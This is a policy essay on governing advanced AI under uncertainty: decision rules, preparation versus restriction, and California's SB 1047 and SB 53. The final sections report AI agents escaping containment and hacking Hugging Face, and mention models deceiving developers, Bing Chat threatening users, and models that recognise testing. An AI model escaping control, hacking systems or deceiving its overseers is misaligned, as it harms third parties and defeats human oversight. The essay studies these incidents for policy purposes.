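The opposite inference is that because nobody knows what AI will do, governments must forbid it until somebody does. It draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious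 or irreversible damage. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread calls for precautions even when the causal links are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for waiting and leaves everything else to judgement. A stronger version forbids whatever might cause serious harm. Sunstein points out in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so anyone who tried to be cautious about all of them could neither act nor do nothing. A ban on advanced AI, for example, would prevent some misuse, but people might also die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, so the stronger version would forbid the ban too.

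### When precaution makes sense

More careful advocates of precaution specify when it applies. Many start from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose 2006 paper Sunstein discusses at length, gives a simple example. Under option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is clearly the sensible choice.

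Maximin is much less sensible when the worst outcomes are close together and the best ones far apart, so Gardiner, adapting the political philosopher John Rawls, limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or people can say so only very unreliably.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that they can secure by following the rule.
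3. The options they would reject under the rule have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. People dispute the fourth, because several of the gravest harms are, in Betz's terms, merely articulated. The second is the most problematic. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also deprive a society of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

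Whether the second condition holds depends on the measure as well as the technology. A government that tests models before release gives up little, but it secures no minimum, because the testers may miss the danger. It would come closer to securing one with an enforceable ban, but it would give up far more. If Cowen is right that AI could help avert other catastrophes, the worst case is a catastrophe even under a ban, and maximin gives no clear reason to prefer the ban.

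In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, with exceptions that the 2024 paper explains in more detail. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses. Officials can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology, compared with banning it, would bring between a loss of $10 million and a gain of $2 billion a year. Under maximin the government would ban it, which would be foolish if a $10 million loss is not serious. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. It might spend everything on preventing the first and have nothing left for lesser harms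 that are 90% likely.

Some economists reject the idea of deep uncertainty because they think unknown probabilities do not exist. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, since their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein answers that one can infer probabilities in the same way from how two Labrador retrievers behave when they hear a mysterious noise. Inferring probabilities from a regulator's choices therefore does not show that the regulator knows the odds, any more than it does for the dogs.

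Sunstein takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often put bounds on a quantity, which is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it whatever the probabilities within that range. For advanced AI, however, the plausible range often runs from a large net benefit to a large net loss, so bounds alone are not enough. Sunstein finds no defensible simple rule for the hardest cases, but considers strong protective measures reasonable where there is an unknown chance of a real catastrophe and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn".

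### What a government can learn by waiting

Waiting has some value because a government that has not yet committed itself can use information that arrives later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Guidance in force until 2023 told United States regulators to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay also has costs. Waiting helps only if useful information arrives while the government can still act on it.

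How the information arrives is a matter of dispute. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed in 2023 that people learn about AI's harms simply as time passes, which favours slow adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use the technology. In Gans's model there are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. Let μ be the probability that AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. A planner who adopts fully at the start expects b − μd in the first period and learns the truth. If AI proves harmful, the planner withdraws it. If not, the second period yields b. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile when

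b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(Gans's paper has a minus sign in the last denominator, but the payoffs in the model give a plus.) Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ, the probability of harm, were below 25%. For a planner who expects to learn, the limit rises to about 39%, because even a bad first period provides useful information. But if nobody can reverse adoption, Gans's formula recommends full adoption at the start only when μ is below about 15%, less than half the limit for a planner who can learn and reverse course.

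*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, reaches a similar view without a model. Howell argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. Howell therefore wants governments to write rules for particular uses and arrange redress and insurance for people who are harmed. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) contrasts this with the approval of new medicines, where the developer must show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it. According to the article, the European Union's AI Act extends that kind of risk management to general-purpose models, for which it is badly suited.

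Learning by use works well for harms that are frequent, visible and limited. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, clients and courts will find out, and the developer can correct it. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, the first clear sign may be an attack. Gans's model leaves this problem out, since the planner always survives to the second period and the damage grows smoothly with adoption. Howell suggests insurance, but insurers set premiums from records of similar losses, and Howell's premise is that no such record exists for these applications. Compensation is also little use after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible.

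Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves. Officials who close borders early in a pandemic may stop the disease even though they know little about it, but if they wait until they know much more, the disease is already inside. The same could happen with AI systems that spread quickly and connect to one another. A government that waits would then learn more but be unable to use what it learned, which is why many people recommend preparing instead.

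### A worked example

The invented figures below show how the choice depends partly on the decision rule and partly on the facts. AI capabilities will turn out to be either dangerous or benign, and the government must choose before it knows which. Each number is the total loss from an option, including any missed benefits of AI. Regret is the difference between the chosen option's loss and the smallest loss any option would have produced, given how capabilities turn out.

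| Option | Loss in the dangerous world | Loss in the benign world | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare | 40 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A government that follows maximin restricts now, because its loss then cannot exceed 30. A government that minimises its greatest regret prepares. Preparing leads to a loss of 40 in the dangerous world, where the best option loses 20, and a loss of 2 in the benign world, where the best option loses 0. Its greatest regret is therefore 20, whereas restricting has a regret of 30 in the benign world.

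To compare expected losses, let p be the probability of the dangerous world. The expected losses are

- wait: 100p
- prepare: 40p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 38p
- restrict now: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p.

On these figures, preparing is better than waiting when p is above 2/62 (about 3%) and better than restricting when p is below 28/48 (about 58%). Someone who puts the probability of danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both vote for preparing, and they can do so without first settling their dispute about capabilities.

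The figures also give the value of information. If p is 20%, preparing has an expected loss of 9.6. A government that could find out which world it was in before choosing would restrict in the dangerous one and wait in the benign one, for an expected loss of 4. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 5.6 to find out, provided that the answer comes before the choice.

Now suppose that preparation works badly, so that its loss in the dangerous world is 90 instead of 40. Preparing then has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 17% and 29%, so the two voters disagree. The greatest regret from preparing rises to 70, and a government that minimises regret now restricts instead. These changes come only from the estimate of how well preparation works, because the uncertainty about AI is the same as before.

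It helps to ask where a figure like 40 could come from. Suppose that a prepared government recognises the danger and acts in time with probability s. If it succeeds, the loss is 20, as with restriction now. If it fails, the loss is 100, as with waiting. Leaving aside the small cost of the preparations, the expected loss in the dangerous world is

20s + 100(1 − s) = 100 − 80s.

A loss of 40 corresponds to s = 75%, and a loss of 90 to s = 12.5%. If s is below 62.5%, restriction brings less regret than preparation. Advocates who tell a legislature to prepare because the future is uncertain are therefore also claiming that a prepared government would probably act in time. That claim is about how officials, companies and courts will behave, and it needs evidence that uncertainty about what AI will do cannot provide.

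Another weakness of minimising regret is that the result can depend on options nobody would choose. If we add a worldwide ban to the original table, with a loss of 5 in the dangerous world and 100 in the benign one, the ban has the greatest regret and the government rejects it. But the lowest loss in the dangerous world is now 5, so preparing has a regret of 35 there, and restriction, whose greatest regret is 30, becomes the choice. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the outcome without changing any fact about the options already on it.

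### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Real decisions involve more than two worlds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such cases, and their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* is a standard reference. (This Popper is no relation of the argument in the previous section, which was Karl's.) The method, robust decision making, reverses the usual order of work. Analysts normally forecast the future and then choose the best policy for it. In robust decision making they start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails:

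1. They write down some candidate policies, the results that matter, and the facts they are unsure of.
2. They use a computer model to work out how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding a sign to watch for and a response to it, and run the futures again.
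5. They show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

In the worked example, suppose that a policy fails if its regret exceeds 30, and that s can vary from 0 to 100%. Preparation then fails only where the danger is real and s is below 62.5%. The analysts would next look for a change that raises s, such as passing a law in advance that lets a regulator suspend a release for thirty days. They would run the futures again, including some in which the regulator misuses this power. A full study of pre-release testing might also vary how fast capabilities grow, whether models recognise when they are being tested, and how many dangerous models come from developers outside the country.

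In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends the method for AI because people who cannot agree on the probabilities may still agree on where a plan would fail. Mengesha thinks current plans would fail when several organisations have to respond together. A company may have rules for its own models but no agreed response if, say, a cyberattack disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file what they would do in specified emergencies. Experiments with climate games give some reason to worry about leaving cooperation to chance. Players stopped investing enough in prevention when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

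Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, describes robust decision analysis as a systematic form of "hypothetical retrospection", which means judging a choice by imagining how one would look back on it from various futures. This approach resembles Karl Popper's demand for severe criticism.

How much support the search gives a policy depends on the computer model. Water planners can calculate what a drought does to a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities lead to harm, so analysts would have to invent many of the links. They also cannot find failures in futures they left out. The search itself requires no probabilities, but decision-makers may still need to judge likelihood when they use the results. If a policy fails in 30 of 1,000 futures and the repair is expensive, they need some idea of how likely those 30 are, and they cannot get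 that from the count alone.

### Radical Optionality

The fullest proposal for preparing comes from Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term and build up the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The essay concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It states four assumptions:

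1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. There is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should respond.
3. A technology of this importance, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. It takes years to build institutions that can provide the oversight, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

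In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits will likely outweigh the risks. The published list omits it, perhaps so that pessimists can accept the argument too. The four remaining assumptions give good reasons to prepare instead of waiting, but no reason to prepare instead of restricting development. Someone could accept all four and still conclude that a government should restrict development while it builds its institutions.

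Winter and Bullock argue for the other half separately. They say that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run, and that governments have a poor record of regulating risks they do not understand. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a United States law on home taping that became mostly obsolete almost immediately because of personal computers. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run chance of catastrophe, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and they note that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. These points have some weight, but they are a version of the missing assumption, and a reader who thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies has little reason to accept it. For such readers, Winter and Bullock add that their measures are politically achievable and compatible with a campaign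 for stricter ones. That is a good reason to support the preparations, but not a reason to limit policy to them.

Most of the measures help governments gather information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information confidentially to an agency, and independent auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers. Governments would evaluate models themselves, share results with allies, hire more technical experts than they currently need, and set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft. Legislatures would let agencies update key definitions, and Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what federal rules should replace them.

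### How small is the burden?

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and have a negligible effect on innovation. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. None of these companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details.

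Sending an email takes little effort, but producing the test results in it may take much more, and the estimate does not apply to every measure on the list. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome than reports, that badly designed reporting rules could harm innovation, and that broad whistleblower protection might make it easier to take trade secrets. Evaluations before release also take time, since METR needs at least a week or two for one round of a standard measurement. In the worked example, if preparing adds a loss of 10 in the benign world instead of 2, it has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 14% and 50%. That range is still wide, but it excludes many of the sceptics whom a policy with almost no burden should have won over.

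They are much less concerned about public money, and think the stakes justify "almost unlimited" spending on these preparations, along with as much effort and political capital as the preparations require. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would repay the cost many times over.

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake can also be used to argue for a ban, which Winter and Bullock resist by pointing out that the potential benefits may be as large as the risks. The calculation supports preparation only if measures that fail to help do no harm, and their own discussion of possible abuse shows that some might do harm. It also doesn't show which measures to fund first. Sunstein's society with a thousand hazards has the same problem, and skilled evaluators and legislators' attention are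 scarcer than money.

### Too late, or too much control

Preparation may come too late. Winter and Bullock say that capacity takes years to build, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If both are right, a government that starts now will not be ready, and s will be low for the systems that matter most. Winter and Bullock accept that there may come a time when preparation is no longer sufficient, but they do not say how to recognize it. Bullock (2026), in a July article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, concedes that people may not agree on when regulation has become a national security imperative. Without an agreed trigger, a government could keep preparing through repeated warnings, each time with a reasonable case for collecting more information.

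The opposite concern is that an agency with the means to regulate will find reasons to do so, or that a government will turn its new powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures only provide information and staff, and that elected bodies can oversee the agencies. Oversight by the White House would not help much if the abuse began there. They take that possibility seriously, and left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because an executive could misuse them.

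This restraint makes the proposal safer but also more likely to fail in an emergency. Officials might learn from an excellent evaluation that a model is dangerous, yet have no legal power to delay its release. Granting that power in advance raises s but also the chance that someone will abuse it, while waiting until the danger is clear means passing a law in the middle of a crisis. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Such rules might ease the conflict, but the legislature must still decide beforehand what the condition is and who determines that it has occurred.

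So far there is more evidence that governments can prepare than that preparation works. Bullock points to the early successes of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The institute shows that a government can recruit capable researchers and examine frontier models. The value of s also depends on what happens after the researchers report a danger. Governments could get some idea of s from unannounced drills in which testers report an invented danger and officials record how long it takes to reach a decision that would legally bind the developer. If the decision regularly took longer than developers take to release a model, the loss from preparing in a dangerous world would be closer to 90 than to 40.

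## California's AI bills and the dispute over evidence-based policy

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is a small trial of the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend. It requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but leaves most safety decisions to them. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. Supporters of SB 53 expected it to produce the missing evidence. Meanwhile, researchers argued about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for.

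### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis, developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols before training such a model, and to be able to shut it down. They could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly independent audit, and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted results, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

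Wiener argued that the leading developers had already promised to test for such dangers, so the bill would only hold them to their word. Opponents, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, said it would slow innovation. Some also feared that companies would stop sharing model weights if they could be held responsible for what others did with a downloaded copy. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they disputed the bill's claims about capability and harm, finding "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help to create weapons.

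Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model for sensitive decisions. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as a California State Assembly committee later quoted the message.

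Newsom did not say what such an analysis would contain, so supporters of the bill could not tell what evidence would have changed his mind. His point about smaller models was also a forecast, and in Betz's terms a merely articulated possibility, like the harms that worried the bill's supporters. It is a fair criticism of the bill's scope but a weaker reason for a veto, because the veto left large models outside the bill's requirements too.

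### The case for a high evidentiary standard

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors stated the demand for evidence more carefully. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks it addresses should meet a high evidentiary standard. This resembles the view that more burdensome laws require stronger evidence, and both leave out the size of the harm a law would prevent.

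Bommasani's group proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the "marginal risk" of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond that already posed by older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. An existing database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before the group proposed it.

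The fourth milestone is more useful than they acknowledge. In July 2025, the group developed it into a call for if-then protocols, which specify in advance how a government will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. If Newsom had published such a protocol with the veto, Wiener would have known what evidence to look for.

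Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen authors had business interests that the 2024 article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. Readers should have known about these interests when they weighed a call to hold off on strong regulation, though a conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong. The group's July 2025 paper lists many of its authors' commercial ties.

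### Is the evidence biased?

Casper and colleagues' main objection is that a high standard of evidence treats risks unequally, because some leave much less evidence than others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing Chat, a web assistant it launched in 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in the associations the model makes. One review found that many tests for harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability.

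Researchers may also favour certain results. A set of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 referred to performance far more often than to users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

These examples give good reason to think that the published record understates some harms, but they don't show by how much. Biases can also lead to harms being overstated. Researchers who fear a catastrophe also choose what to study, and a developer may gain from exaggerating the power of its product. Casper and colleagues look mainly for biases that hide danger, so a legislator can't use their list to work out how far to correct the record overall.

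They also warn against neglecting harms that have no precedent, and cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. But engineers already had evidence of the danger. Hot gas had damaged the seals of the booster rockets on earlier shuttle launches, and some engineers had argued against launching in cold weather, but managers overruled them. The disaster therefore supports counting evidence about how a system might fail, but does little to support acting without evidence. A standard that counted damaged seals would have stopped the launch, even though no shuttle had yet crashed.

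### Tobacco, fossil fuels and saccharin

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess who was speaking. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the 2024 letter on SB 1047, and one from the physicist Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change in 1990. All three say that the evidence does not yet justify action, and they are hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues infer that companies facing regulation call for more evidence in order to delay it.

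Asking for more evidence can be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another, so the comparison depends on what people already knew. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and estimated that average male smokers had nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers. The doctor who asked for more evidence a year later was disregarding a great deal of existing evidence.

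In climate science, a well-tested theory came before the observations. A 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that emissions would add to the natural greenhouse effect, but expected unequivocal detection to take at least another decade. Singer was right about the gaps in the observations, but physics already gave strong reason to expect warming.

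The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting early. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that the gases in spray cans would damage it. The United States banned most spray-can uses of these gases in 1978, acting on a known chemical mechanism seven years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. In 2024 the supporters of SB 1047 had neither a record of mass-casualty harms nor a comparable theory of how a future model would cause them. The history therefore shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand was unreasonable in 2024.

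The closest parallel is that companies in both industries hold evidence that outsiders lack. Fossil fuel companies misled the public while their internal reports predicted severe harm, as Bommasani's group also notes. AI developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, though keeping evidence private is different from denying what it shows.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Casper and colleagues take tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway studied campaigns that misled the public. Such a list can't show how often people who ask for more evidence turn out to be right. It leaves out the sweetener saccharin, which US regulators proposed banning in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and asked for more research, which eventually showed that the tumours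 arose through a mechanism that does not operate in people. A year earlier, the government had vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

Such false alarms may be uncommon. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine false alarms, including saccharin and swine flu. That helps Casper and colleagues' argument, but the count may be too low, because people often stop studying an activity once a rule ends it and may never discover that it was safe. No one has counted all the times officials waited for evidence, so there is no reliable rate for either kind of error.

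### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that the less a government understands, the more it needs process rules.

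They propose fifteen objectives. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks, and developers would register their frontier models. For each model, developers would document its intended uses and basic facts, their own risk assessment and an independent one, their plans for reducing risks, their monitoring after release, their security, their computing resources and any shutdown procedures. Regulators would see all these documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The last three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

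The table counts how many of the fifteen each government met in February 2025, according to the assessment by Casper and colleagues.

| Government | Fully met | Partly met, in law or in a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 7 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| United States | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

The seven governments fully met 21 of a possible 105 objectives (fifteen each), or one in five. None fully required an independent risk assessment, the objective most likely to reveal whether a developer's own assessment is right. The count treats all fifteen objectives as equally important and includes rules that had yet to produce any evidence. It therefore measures how many evidence-seeking policies governments had adopted and is a poor measure of how much they had learned.

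Casper and colleagues expect the documents to change developers' behaviour as well as inform the state. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may later use the record in court. A company that has to keep records and show them to outsiders would have a reason to fix the problems it finds. If this works, however, the burden on developers is more than paperwork, because the records expose them to lawsuits and perhaps to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if lawmakers go further because of the information, evidence-based policy is working as it should. This is a good answer to anyone who fears an automatic slide towards regulation, but it means that the full burden of a disclosure rule depends on what the records reveal.

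Their other reply to complaints about burdens is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The rules would therefore place little extra burden on those companies, but would also produce less new evidence from them. They would produce more from developers that had made no such promises or had not kept them.

### Where the two camps agree

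By July 2025 Bommasani's group also wanted policy to produce evidence. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues propose most of the same measures. They also apply a demanding standard to substantive rules, as Bommasani's group does to highly committal ones.

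On this reasoning, both camps could have supported much of SB 1047. Its audit and incident-reporting requirements were process rules that would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. The limited evidence was mainly a reason to oppose the ban on releasing dangerous models, but Newsom vetoed the whole bill.

Some differences remain. Casper and colleagues would require independent assessments, while Bommasani's group would only encourage developers to work with outside testers. Bommasani's group also recommends measures that are useful whether or not AI adds much risk, such as closer attention to companies that sell the biological materials an attacker would need. These measures avoid part of the dispute about AI capabilities, but Casper and colleagues say little about them.

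Neither camp has a rule for a severe risk that remains hard to measure after years of gathering evidence. Under the group's standard, a government should presumably still avoid highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence doesn't have to be decisive, but they don't say what would outweigh it.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Bommasani helped write its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, drew on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulation, a broader range of evidence than the phrase "empirical trajectory analysis" might suggest. The report took no side on particular bills but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies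 disclose what they know and others check it.

In July Wiener expanded SB 53 into a disclosure bill based on this report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law sets no safety standard beyond what each company has promised.

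*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called these "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes a belief that disclosure will build the information infrastructure future policy will need.

Late amendments reduced the information the law could produce. According to the Assembly's analysis, they removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and a duty to report incidents that caused no harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that amendments also narrowed who can claim whistleblower protection. The final text covers employees whose job involves managing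 the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have no protection.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a systematic way to check compliance, the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns instead of too much paperwork, with companies filing summaries even when nothing has changed and burying the important information.

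### Do disclosure rules need support too?

People defend disclosure rules by arguing that they are cheap and produce evidence. Even if both claims are true, the rules still need support.

Suppose that a disclosure law costs c a year and that a better decision about AI would be worth V. Let a be the chance that in a given year the disclosures contain something important that officials did not know, b the chance that it is accurate and clear enough to use, and d the chance that officials then act on it in time. The law is worth having when

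a × b × d × V > c.

If V is 100 times c, the law is worth its cost only when the product of the three chances exceeds 1%. With a at 0.3, b at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the product is 3%, well above that threshold. If legislators narrow the reporting rules and this lowers a to 0.05, the product drops to 0.5%, and the law is no longer worth its cost unless the amendments also cut that cost by more than half.

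The claim that the law will produce useful evidence is a claim about its effects, and critics can test it like any other. Experience in other industries gives it some support. Aviation authorities, for example, learn a great deal from reports of near misses, in which nobody is hurt. But California's legislators removed near-miss reports from SB 53, so the aviation example supports the earlier version of the bill better than the one that became law.

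Popper's followers could accept a separate argument for disclosure. Outsiders can't severely test a developer's safety claims if they don't know what the claims are or how the developer reached them. Published frameworks at least give critics specific claims to criticize, but critics would need access to the models or internal records to find out whether those claims are true.

### The first year of SB 53

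In July 2026, in the law's first year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

This is because the law requires a company to report losing control of a model as such only if someone is killed or injured, and to report a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable. SB 1047 would plausibly have covered the hack, because its broader definition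 included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the companies themselves. They disclosed dozens in the months around the attack, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) traces cases involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. SB 53 may have encouraged disclosure indirectly, since a company that has published a safety framework may find it harder to keep quiet when something goes wrong, but nobody has shown how large this effect is. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

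Outsiders could check very little. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and says that their risk reports consistently understate threats. The overview is short and has no systematic comparison to support this claim, but the lack of independent checks also makes it hard to refute. Two newer California laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a register of people who audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

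The Attorney General used stronger powers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks. In November the state sued, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit may yield more evidence than the required disclosures have, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. If it does, it would test Casper and colleagues' argument about written records.

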